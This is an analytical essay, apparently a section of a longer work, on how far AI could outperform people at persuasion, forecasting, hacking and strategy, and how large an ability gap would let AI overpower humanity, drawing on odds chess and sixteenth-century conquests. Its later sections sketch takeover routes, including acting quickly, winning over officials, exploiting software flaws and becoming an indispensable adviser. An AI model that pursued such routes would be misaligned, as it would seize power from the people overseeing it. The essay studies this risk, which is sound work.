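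But if one side is better at everything that counts, it leads whatever weights are chosen. Yudkowsky illustrated this in 2025 with a parable about Mr Humman, a small-town chess player who believes that he belongs to the "top tier". He thinks top players have different strengths and none is really better than the others. He gives himself a 40 percent chance against a visiting International Master, a title that in the story requires a rating of at least 2,400. A neighbour works out that those odds would need a rating of about 2,330, far above Humman's own. Humman loses badly, then proposes that he and the master play as a team to cover each other's weaknesses.

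Humman is right that a chess rating combines many separate skills, but he fails to see that the master is better at nearly all of them. The master's move would be stronger than his in most positions, so one number predicts their results very well. The neighbour later argues that people make the same mistake when they reject the idea of superhuman intelligence because intelligence is complicated, since the same reasoning would imply that a person is not cleverer than a squirrel.

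The parable shows that complexity alone does not rule out a clear ranking. But not every contest is like chess. In rock-paper-scissors, each choice beats one other and loses to another, so none is best. If contests between minds were mostly like that, a more capable AI could still lose regularly to people with the right style.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, studied how much real games depend on skill and how much on rock-paper-scissors cycles between styles of play. They picture all the ways of playing a game as a spinning top, with height for skill and width for the number of cycles at that level of skill. The top is narrow at the bottom, where players try to lose, and widest among fairly weak players, whose styles can beat each other in circles. It narrows again near the strongest play, where skill decides most results and style matters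 less.

The middle can be extremely wide. Czarnecki and colleagues prove this by treating a player's early moves as a code. If each player can send *n* bits of information before the result is settled, players can signal which of about 2ⁿ strategies they are using, then win or deliberately lose according to a list. The list can contain any pattern of results, including one long cycle in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In Go, players have room to send at least 1,000 bits, so the game contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. People trying to win would not use these strategies, because they require losing on purpose to some opponents.

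The proof covers only the wide middle, so the narrowing near the top needs separate evidence. Czarnecki and colleagues found the spinning-top shape in nine games, using collections of strategies. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found it in real chess games from two websites, and *JiangJun* (2023) found it in more than 10,000 real games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. In xiangqi, cycles were most common among players with middling results and became rarer as results got better or worse.

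Human affairs may not have this shape. Czarnecki and colleagues chose games that people enjoy because players improve with practice. Each game has fixed rules and two sides with opposite aims. Politics and war have many sides, which start with unequal resources and can form alliances or change the rules. A skilful negotiator might do well against one government and badly against another for reasons that have little to do with overall skill.

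Even in games, a very strong AI can have weaknesses that weaker opponents learn to exploit. Czarnecki and colleagues mention OpenAI Five, a system that was strong against most opponents in the video game Dota 2 but had habits that human players could exploit after studying how it played.

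## How far can AI surpass people in the skills that bring power?

AI can surpass people only at tasks where better-than-human performance is possible. Two careful players of noughts and crosses always draw, so no machine, however intelligent, could beat a careful child. Grace calls the room for improvement above the best human performance "headroom". She guesses that there is a lot of it in the skills that matter, but calls the question open. In recent experiments AI clearly outperformed human experts at persuading strangers by text, and it has roughly matched the best human forecasters.

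### Where there is room to improve

Grace gives three reasons why a task might leave little room for improvement beyond what people can do. First, people may already do it almost perfectly, as with solving a Rubik's cube. Second, they may already get most of the value from it. Grace guesses that forks are 95 percent as good as they can be, so even a brilliant designer could improve them only slightly. Third, doing better may quickly become too difficult for anyone, however intelligent.

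Weather forecasting becomes too difficult in this way. The weather is chaotic, which means that tiny errors in measuring today's conditions grow into large errors in the forecast. Suppose the errors double every two days. A forecaster whose measurements are *k* times as accurate can then see further ahead by

2 × log₂(*k*) days

Measurements 1,000 times as accurate would extend weather forecasts by about 20 days, and measurements a million times as accurate would extend them by about 40. An AI with far better information than any meteorologist could therefore forecast only a few weeks further ahead.

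Other tasks are hard because the number of possibilities grows so quickly. A van driver with 20 deliveries can make them in about 2.4 billion billion different orders, and a 21st delivery multiplies that number by 21. A computer that checked every order would then have to be 21 times as fast to finish in the same time. But the driver only needs a good order, and much simpler methods can find one that is nearly as good as the best, so being unable to find the perfect answer may matter little in practice.

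Chaos and complexity limit machines as well as people, but we can't infer from this how close people already are to the limit. Researchers have to measure that separately for each task.

Competitions are different because a small lead can decide the result. A sprinter who is 1 percent faster than everyone else finishes only slightly sooner but wins the race. Grace expects plenty of room for improvement in competitive tasks, since extra skill stays valuable as long as the opponent keeps competing. Elections, lawsuits, wars and markets are all partly competitions, so a small lead could matter far more there than in designing forks. The benefit disappears if both sides get the same help. Grace imagines incredible AI prosecutors facing incredible AI defence lawyers, with everything else unchanged.

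Grace also expects room for AI to do better than people where slow thinking holds people back and where they use inefficient methods, as they do in mental arithmetic. She notices that she thinks about macroeconomics mostly with her intuitions about water.

### The case that people are already near the limit

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that few important tasks resemble chess, in which AI far outperforms people. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", quoted in a reply by the AI Futures Project, argues that randomness limits how far error can be reduced in many areas of life, and that "human performance is essentially near that limit." They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the human forecasters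 work in teams and use simple software.

Forecasters' scores show what unavoidable error means. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the real chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster says *f*, the score to expect is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

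Only the second part depends on the forecaster's judgement. Suppose a candidate has a 70 percent chance of winning and a forecaster says 80 percent. The unavoidable part is 0.21 and the forecaster's mistake adds 0.01, so perfect judgement would lower the expected score from 0.22 to 0.21.

However, the unavoidable part depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who had seen better polls might know that this candidate's chance was really 90 percent, which would reduce the unavoidable part to 0.09. So even if people's judgement was already excellent, an AI could beat them by reading far more than any person does.

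The AI Futures Project, a group that expects much faster progress in AI than Narayanan and Kapoor do, accepts that some forecasting error is unavoidable but sees no reason why human accuracy should be the limit. The fastest person runs at about 25 miles per hour, but other things can go faster. Evolution did not select people for good Brier scores, which measure the accuracy of probability forecasts. Human forecasting has also improved. In 1980 professional pundits would have looked like the best possible forecasters. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified a small group of "superforecasters" who outperformed earlier forecasters, and teams with statistical tools later outperformed individual superforecasters.

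This is a good reason to doubt that the limit is exactly at the human level, but it could still be just above that level. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting may have little room left for improvement and that its opponents chose their example well.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI's abilities to take a long time to affect society. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe a long chain of causes between an increase in AI's capability and its social effects, and write that the benefits and risks arise when people put AI to use. Narayanan adds in slides on *AI as Normal Technology* that evaluating a model does not show whether products built on it are useful. Outperforming people in a controlled test is therefore weaker evidence about power than outperforming them by the same amount in the real world.

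### Does long-term strategy reward extra intelligence?

Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, accept that AI may surpass people in many fields, including software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science. They doubt that it will have much advantage at strategy, the planning over years that running a country or a company depends on. They argue that events become more uncertain the further ahead a planner looks, until even the most sophisticated model predicts no better than a simple rule of thumb. They conclude that extra intelligence helps most with tasks of medium length.

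Barak and Edelman compare a firm whose human chief executive has AI engineers and advisers with a firm run entirely by AI. People can test an engineer's bridge or program before relying on it, but they can't test a ten-year strategy this way, so a board would have to trust the AI executive blindly. Barak and Edelman expect the AI engineers to be extremely valuable and the AI executive to add little. In their view, a dangerous AI would have to beat people helped by other AI systems, which is harder than beating people alone.

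Barak and Edelman's evidence from human careers comes from the Swedish military tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average and economists about 1.0. Members of parliament and the heads of large companies scored lower but earned more. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent of scorers.

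These averages are weak evidence about the value of intelligence in each job, because medical schools select people by their academic results, while parties and boards also look for other qualities. The same figures also show that chief executives' ability rises with the size of the company, from 0.4 standard deviations above average in firms of 10 to 24 people to 0.6 in firms of 25 to 249 and 0.85 in larger ones. This pattern is some evidence that intelligence helps with long-term decisions.

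Forecasting research also suggests that skill can let people predict much further ahead. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. If human affairs were as chaotic as the weather in the earlier example, a modest difference in skill could not have let people predict five times further ahead. We can't tell from this finding whether a still better forecaster could see 1,500 days ahead.

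Barak and Edelman also argue that AI is harder to train on long tasks. A system that learns by trial and error needs to succeed sometimes, and longer tasks give it more chances to fail. If each action has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end, the system completes a 100-action task about 37 percent of the time. It completes a 1,000-action task only about once in 23,000 attempts, which leaves it almost no successes to learn from.

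Developers have made progress against this problem since 2022. Even Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, now acknowledges mounting evidence of AI agents working for very long periods on certain kinds of task, with little or no human help and without getting stuck. This weakens the claim that AI cannot learn to do long tasks. The evidence is less relevant to political or business strategy if people can test and repeat the results of these long tasks, as they can with a large computer program.

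One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay pointed out that an AI would need only one brilliant long-term strategy, whereas Barak and Edelman would have to show that every such strategy fails. Another reader objected that scientists also pursue goals for decades, while many chief executives think mainly about the next quarter. Barak and Edelman's own footnote on chess gives another reason for doubt. Teams of people and programs used to beat programs playing alone, but no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since programs became much stronger, presumably because the people no longer added anything. If the same happened in long-term strategy, the human chief executive would not help the AI engineers.

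### Persuasion

Persuasion matters for power because most leaders need voters, employees or soldiers to cooperate. Barak and Edelman were sceptical about AI's prospects here because superior intelligence can be of little help in persuading someone, as when an adult tries to talk a child out of a toy.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI and people persuade in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk to a person or one of several AI models, and did not tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

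The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to champion debaters. The table shows how far each group moved people's views compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

| Persuaders | Number | Change in views (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
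| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation, and the best of them could win £1,000. AI still moved people's views about one and a half times as far as they did. The debaters led random members of the public by 3.6 points, and AI led the debaters by more than that. After coaching, the debaters were 5.0 points ahead of the public and 4.1 points behind AI.

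Coaching did not close the gap. In two four-hour sessions, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any stage of their earlier conversations. Their average improved by one point, which could be chance. The researchers also estimated how persuasive each of the 275 people in the first two experiments was, and even the best fell four points short of AI.

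The AI's advantage in persuasion came mainly from speed. The coached debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the debaters vanished. These limits cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and readers could hardly tell them apart.

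AI therefore did not argue better than a champion when it was held to the same length and speed. That result would matter in a debate with equal speaking time, but few real contests impose such limits. A campaign that can answer every question instantly and at length has an advantage even if its sentences are no better than its rival's.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People received a £1 bonus and could give some or all of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser increased it by 7 pence.

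Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. AI was still ahead by 1.5 points. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

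These controlled tests were easier for a persuader than much of real life. The participants were paid to take part and gave a stranger their attention for several minutes. Only one side made its case in each conversation, whereas voters hear from rivals who may have the same AI. Someone the audience already trusts might also do better than the strangers in these experiments. When a campaign tries to influence millions of people, the number it reaches can matter more than how persuasive each message is.

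The results count against the view that skilled people are already close to the limit of persuasion. They don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's exact prediction, which was about getting people to act against their own interests. Donors gave up at most £1, and many may have been glad to help the charity.

### Forecasting

Forecasting is the other skill that Narayanan and Kapoor chose. Scott Alexander calls their prediction a great test case in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten. If AI stops at the level of the best human forecasters, the human level may be special in some way, and persuasion and research might have similar limits. If AI goes far beyond them, we should expect the same in other skills. Alexander thought the answer would become fairly clear within a year and decisive within two.

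AI has reached that level quickly. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a seasonal Cup in which people and AI systems predict events such as election results. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one AI entrant came 37th of 551 in summer 2025 and 23rd that autumn. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that an AI would win that summer's Cup at 15 percent. According to Hindustan Times, an AI won on 5 September, and other AI systems came second and fifth.

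A single Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects the results. Metaculus also compares a team of the ten best AI entrants with a team of ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the AI team's scores, where zero means a tie and a negative number means the professionals won.

| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
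| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The difference in the summer of 2026 was far too small to show which team was better. Only the best AI systems had reached this level, since a team of all 274 entrants scored −12.1. People still took the top four places when Wilson ranked everybody individually.

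A separate comparison had a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the typical superforecaster on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events and so depend more on judgement. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on newer questions, and this estimate becomes less reliable with time.

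AI therefore has no clear lead in accuracy over the best human forecasters, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far. Whether it continues to hold depends on whether AI forecasters keep improving. Nearly all of these questions have answers within months, so the results are not evidence about the long-term strategy Barak and Edelman had in mind. Alexander doubts that AI forecasters would do better than sensible people on questions about how society will change over decades.

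Even with equal accuracy, AI has a large advantage in speed and cost. Alexander asked FutureSearch's AI forecaster whether the number of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave a probability of 7 percent, citing 212 sources, and the forecast took five minutes and cost $8. A human superforecaster he consulted said 5 to 10 percent. Hiring a team of superforecasters could take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, so only a few institutions do it, and only for very important questions. An organisation with AI forecasters could check hundreds of decisions a day.

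Prediction markets, where people bet on events, provide some real-world evidence about how well AI can forecast. Hindustan Times reports that a developer behind the AI forecasting firm Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the market Kalshi. However, people hear about the winners of risky bets much more often than the losers. FutureSearch's portfolio, which began at $100,000, had grown by 6 percent since June.

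The Preseen developer told Alexander that he couldn't repeat his success, because his AI had already taken the easy money and others now had similar systems. Growing by the same factor again would have required winning more than $100 billion. A forecaster in a market profits from other people's mistakes, so there is less profit to make as those mistakes disappear, even if the forecaster keeps improving.

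### Computer security, mathematics and science

Hacking and mathematics suit AI for the reason Barak and Edelman gave, that people can judge the results right away. An intruder either gets into a system or doesn't, and mathematicians can check a proof no matter who found it. Checking is usually much easier than discovering. Physicists took centuries to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates now learn it in a few years.

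In computer security, even a low success rate can be enough. If each attempt at an attack has an independent 1 in 20 chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works is 99.4 percent. An AI can make those attempts quickly and cheaply, although defenders may notice the early failures and block the rest.

The UK AI Security Institute measures how often AI models complete simulated cyberattacks in controlled tests. The completion rates don't show how large a lead a model has over the best human hackers unless those hackers attempt the same attacks. They also don't show how the model would do against a company whose staff are watching for intruders.

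How far AI can surpass people at hacking also depends on the defence. Barak and Edelman suggest that people with AI tools could make much wider use of formally verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof that it behaves as intended. If such a program really had no flaws, greater intelligence would not help an attacker break it, just as it doesn't help anyone beat a perfect player at noughts and crosses. The attacker would have to find a weakness elsewhere, for example by deceiving an employee.

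AI has produced results in mathematics that people had not. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, used to think that language models were poor at finding new insights near the frontier of knowledge. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says this is clearly no longer true, since they can now solve important open problems in mathematics. These are real-world achievements rather than test scores, provided that someone other than the developer has checked the proofs.

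An AI that solves an open problem is ahead of everyone on that problem, but the size of its lead depends on how hard people had tried to solve it. Hundreds of specialists have failed to solve some open problems, while others have had hardly any attention. An AI can also attempt thousands of problems and solve only a few, which shows a great capacity for work but not necessarily deeper insight than the best mathematicians have.

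Most other sciences need experiments as well as thought. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that new knowledge about medicine or economic policy often requires trials on people, and that society will not and should not allow AI to speed up these trials much. The AI Futures Project replies that a more capable AI could learn more from less data. For example, teenagers learn to drive in a few months, while self-driving cars have taken decades. ChatGPT also has hundreds of millions of conversations a day, and a system that learned efficiently might discover a great deal about people from them without formal experiments.

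Better learning could reduce the number of experiments, but some experiments take a fixed amount of time. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, and six of those years are trials in patients. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need six years, so development would be only about 1.7 times as fast. It could choose better drugs to test and run many trials at once, but it could not learn in a week whether a drug is safe to take for five years.

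## How large a gap would let AI overpower humanity?

Nobody has measured how large a gap in ability would let AI overpower humanity, and nobody could safely test it. The available estimates come from contests in which one side had more skill and the other had more resources. Chess programs beat strong players after giving up a rook, and a few hundred Spaniards brought down the Aztec empire with the help of many thousands of local allies. Both cases show that ability can make up for a shortage of resources, but we can't tell from them how large a shortage AI could overcome with a given advantage in ability. A modest change in what we assume about this can change the estimated gap a thousandfold.

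Whether AI could overpower humanity depends on the relative gap, which is the difference in ability between AI and people at the tasks that would decide a conflict between them. An AI far ahead of everyone at mathematics might have no lead at all in a conflict over who controls the power stations.

### Chess with missing pieces

Chess players have long evened mismatched games by removing some of the stronger player's pieces, which they call giving odds. These games show how much missing material a lead in skill can make up for. Since about 2023, volunteers have been building versions of the open-source program Leela Chess Zero that start with missing pieces when they play people.

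In November 2025, players in Jerusalem played against a version of the chess program Leela that started without a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela won 18 of the 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5. The players had an average Elo rating of 2,166, strong club level, and each had 90 minutes per game plus 30 seconds per move. Leela moved within seconds and played up to a dozen games at once on a home computer. Every winning player had an accuracy of at least 97 percent, a score that compares each move with a top program's choices. Some players with scores above 90 percent lost.

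Leela does better still when people have less time. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman describes three matches between Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess. Nakamura lost 14 to 2 when Leela started without a knight and 9.5 to 4.5 when it started without a rook. He drew a match of even faster games in which Leela started without a queen.

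Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 fast games in which Leela started without its queen and the human without a knight. Several grandmasters failed. Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest fast players, had a losing record on his first day but eventually won 20 to 14.

| What Leela gave up | Opponent | Time per player | Leela's share of the points |
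|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 83% |
| Rook | grandmasters in the world's top 50 | mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 75% |
| Rook | players in Jerusalem | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 71% |
| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | 41% |

The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games, its engine Leela would be evenly matched without a rook against an opponent rated about 2,400, and without a knight against one rated about 2,600. The second estimate is close to the limit of what Leela can do. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* records a slow match that Benjamin narrowly won with an extra knight.

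These ratings give a rough estimate of how large a rating lead a missing piece offsets. If Leela would be rated about 3,500 with all its pieces, a little below the best program of 2020, then giving up a rook offsets a lead of about 1,100 Elo points, and giving up a knight offsets about 900. With equal pieces, a player with a lead of 1,100 Elo points scores about 560 times as much as the opponent.

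That overwhelming lead makes up for surprisingly little missing material. A pawn is usually counted as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, so each side starts with 39 points. Leela without a rook still has 34, or 87 percent of its opponent's total. A side with a thousandth of its opponent's resources would have the equivalent of a twenty-fifth of a pawn, and no chess program could win with that.

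The handicap that the stronger side can overcome also depends on what kind of skill it has. An amateur rated about 1,100 won nine games out of ten against Stockfish, an ordinary chess program, when Stockfish started without a queen. Against the version of Leela that specialises in playing without a queen, people need to be close to international master level to break even in fast games. Stockfish is far stronger than any human player, but it chooses moves assuming its opponent will reply well. The specialised Leela keeps the position complicated until its opponent makes mistakes.

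Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) gives a similar comparison at the same handicap. Playing without one knight, Komodo Dragon, another superhuman program, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three matches against grandmasters. Leela's specialised version later won 14 of 18 games against Lenderman and lost 2. The opponents differed and the Lenderman match was unofficial, but the improvement is too large for those differences alone to explain. A 2023 estimate of how much material a superhuman program could give up and still beat a grandmaster would have been too low.

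### What chess leaves out

In some ways odds chess makes ability look more powerful than it would be in a struggle for control of the world. Leela had trained specifically for odds games, and by December 2025 its odds versions had played more than a million of them. An AI would have no such practice at seizing power. Chess also has fixed rules and no hidden information, whereas a plan to seize power would depend on how particular people, machines and governments reacted, and a mistake might alert everyone.

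The online results probably also overstate Leela's strength. According to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, people who start to win tend to stop or switch to a harder handicap, while people who keep losing find it interesting and keep playing. Many also copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than they would against a person. The Jerusalem games had prize money and a fixed schedule, so they are better evidence.

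Most importantly, the human players had no computer help. A beginner with an extra rook and an ordinary chess program on a phone would almost certainly beat Leela.

In other ways, chess may understate the power of ability. Both players see the whole board and know from the first move that they are opponents, so neither can prepare in secret or pretend to be on the other's side. Nor can they invent new pieces or persuade the opponent's pieces to change sides. An AI that started with almost nothing could perhaps do the real-world equivalent of all these things.

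The outcome would depend partly on how much time people had to think. With a rook missing, Leela performed at about 2,900 Elo against top grandmasters in fast games but at about 2,300 in the slow games in Jerusalem, so people gained around 600 points from having longer to think. An AI that acted within minutes would force people to play something like fast chess. If people could slow the conflict down, for example by cutting off the AI's access to computers while they investigated, they would regain much of that advantage.

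Extra resources also help only people who can use them. An extra knight is worth something like 1,000 Elo points when the weaker player is a master, but perhaps 50 between eight-year-olds, who often lose pieces anyway. Humanity would start any contest with AI owning nearly everything, but it could waste much of that advantage if governments didn't agree that they were in a contest or couldn't decide what to do.

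### Three conquests

In the European conquests of the sixteenth century, the invaders gained control of resources that had belonged to their opponents. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, uses three of these conquests to argue that a small force with a modest advantage can sometimes take over a large region.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people. Cortés took the emperor hostage in the Aztec capital, lost the city in an uprising, and retreated to the city-state of Tlaxcala, where he organised a revolt against the Aztecs. When he returned to attack the capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors.

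Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an epidemic and a civil war. He invited the emperor to a meeting, captured him there and gave orders through him for months. Spain took another forty years to secure the whole region.

Afonso de Albuquerque usually commanded about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. Between 1506 and 1513 he carried out a plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, sometimes against enemies who had more cannon than he did.

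Better weapons helped in all three cases, but Kokotajlo doubts that they were enough. He does not think 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. He suspects that the conquerors also won through skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier expeditions. They judged well whom to ally with and when they could break a promise. Their opponents had never met anyone like them and often misjudged what they would do. An AI might therefore need only a similar lead over its opponents in these skills, not the ability to persuade anyone of anything.

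Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. They do count against one part of the Mensa argument. As far as anybody knows, the Spaniards were no more intelligent than the Aztecs, so a very large shift in power happened without a gap in raw intelligence. The gap was in experience and equipment, so the conquests also don't show how much power a gap in intelligence would bring.

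### Disease and local allies

Many historians think such accounts give the Europeans too much credit. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo writes that the Spanish could not have brought down the Aztec empire without native allies. The most important were the Tlaxcaltecs, who had resisted the empire for decades before Cortés arrived. They gave him tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the country, food and a refuge.

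In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall argues that native people saw the conquest as a civil war among themselves, in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part.

By Kokotajlo's own figures, the army that took the Aztec capital was about 1 percent Spanish and roughly as large as the army defending it. The final battle is therefore not an example of a thousand people defeating a hundred thousand. The puzzle is how 500 newcomers came to lead, and later rule, a coalition of that size.

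Part of the explanation, according to Carballo, is that states in the region usually dominated and taxed their neighbours without governing them directly, so the allies expected much the same from Spain. Spain wanted direct control. The Tlaxcaltecs kept partial self-government for the rest of the century, but the allies as a whole had helped to create an outcome they did not foresee.

The closest parallel for AI would be a group of people who rely on an AI's advice to defeat their rivals and later find that they cannot do without it. Kokotajlo himself imagines a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, after which the advisers are the real rulers. On this view, the AI's own resources hardly matter at first, because the people fighting already have armies and money.

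A second objection is that disease helped the Spaniards win. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, and Europeans had far more immunity to it than the Aztecs did. Kokotajlo replies that it arrived after Cortés had captured the emperor, that it also killed Cortés's allies, and that it played no part in Albuquerque's success. He argues that even if disease had destroyed nine-tenths of the Aztecs' strength, they would still have been far stronger than 500 Spaniards.

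Critics answer that when a society loses most of its people and its leaders, its ability to fight falls by a much larger share than its population, because too few people are left to give orders or bring in the harvest. They also point to Africa, where Europeans had no such advantage from disease and conquered most of the interior only in the late nineteenth century.

Historians have disagreed about how deadly Mexico's first smallpox epidemic was. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1994) discusses a revisionist article by Francis Brooks, who thought the outbreak was mild. If Brooks was right, Kokotajlo's case is stronger, at least for Mexico. The epidemic in Peru is harder to discount, since it had killed the previous Inca emperor and helped start the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

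Disease does not complicate the example of Albuquerque's campaign, but his aims were smaller, since he took ports rather than empires. The New York Journal of Books' review of *Empires of the Weak*, a book on European expansion, gives another reason for this kind of success. Asian states cared mainly about land and were largely indifferent to trade and war at sea, so Europeans won control there by default. On land, Europeans usually deferred to the strong states of Asia and Africa.

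Europeans with a modest advantage mostly avoided opponents they could not beat, so the record contains few spectacular defeats. This weakens Kokotajlo's claim that he did not choose only the successes. But an AI could also avoid contests it would lose and wait for a war or an epidemic. The conquests are best read as evidence that a modest advantage can be enough in unusually favourable conditions.

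### A simple model of resources and ability

A formula makes it easier to see what these examples leave open. Suppose that

power = resources × ability^*k*

The exponent *k* describes how well ability substitutes for resources. If *k* is 0, ability makes no difference. If *k* is 1, doubling a side's ability is as good as doubling its resources. The side with fewer resources draws level when

ability ratio = (resource ratio)^(1/*k*)

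where the first ratio is its ability divided by its opponent's, and the second is its opponent's resources divided by its own. The table shows the ability ratio it needs.

| Share of the opponent's resources | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 100 | 10 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| One thousandth | 1 million | 1,000 | 32 | 10 |
| One millionth | 1 trillion | 1 million | 1,000 | 100 |

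A side with a thousandth of its opponent's resources needs to be 10 times as able if *k* is 3 and a million times as able if *k* is 0.5. How large a gap would be dangerous therefore depends mainly on *k*, which nobody has measured for the kinds of contest that decide who holds power.

Two of these values have a basis in military theory that the engineer Frederick Lanchester described during the First World War. The value *k* = 1 applies when soldiers fight hand to hand in a narrow pass. Only equal numbers from each side can fight at once, so an army's strength is its size multiplied by the skill of each soldier.

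With guns, everyone can fire at everyone, so each side's losses per minute are proportional to the number of enemies multiplied by their skill. The battle is even if both sides lose the same fraction of their soldiers per minute, which happens when skill × number² is equal on both sides. An army outnumbered a thousand to one would need soldiers a million times as skilled to be evenly matched, as when *k* = 0.5. Real battles follow neither rule closely, but the second shows why a small force should avoid an open fight against a large one.

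*k* can be higher when ability helps at several stages whose effects multiply. Suppose a plan's success depends on how good the idea is, how well people carry it out and how well they hide it. If doubling ability doubles all three, the plan becomes eight times as effective, so *k* is 3.

For some tasks, resources can't replace ability. In Grace's example of a mathematical problem that is just beyond the best person, adding more people never helps. For others, such as getting past a perfect defence, greater ability doesn't help. So *k* differs between contests, and a side with few resources but great ability would try to fight where *k* is high. An AI that looked for flaws in software or tried to win over officials would have a better chance than one that started a shooting war.

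A deeper problem with the formula is that ability has no natural unit. "1,000 times the ability", like "twice the IQ", means nothing until someone defines it. In chess, one could define the ability ratio as the ratio of the two players' expected scores with equal pieces. By that definition, an ability ratio of about 560 makes up for a missing rook, and *k* is roughly 0.02. With that value, a side with a thousandth of the resources would need an ability ratio more than a hundred digits long. This absurd result shows that a value of *k* from one contest, with one measure of ability, can't be applied to another.

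Resources also change during a contest, while the formula treats them as fixed. Cortés started with 500 men and two years later led an army at least 160 times as large. Resources can also grow peacefully. If an AI began with a thousandth of everyone else's resources and doubled them each year while the rest grew by 3 percent, it would catch up in a little over ten years. Such an AI would mainly need to be good at earning money and gaining trust, and its success would depend on whether people let it own or control anything.

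### Proposed thresholds

Writers on AI risk have described the dangerous level of ability in several ways, none based on measurement. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world completely. This makes clear what to worry about, but because it defines the lead by its result, it doesn't specify how capable an AI would have to be.

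In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares define superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and planning, wherever there is room to do much better than people. They argue that people would lose to such a mind even though nobody can say how, just as an amateur can be sure of losing to a top chess program without knowing which moves it will play. Odds chess, in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces, supports this when the handicap is small, but the amateur wins when it is large enough. Being confident that people would lose therefore also requires a claim about resources, and they expect a superintelligence to be able to get the resources it lacks.

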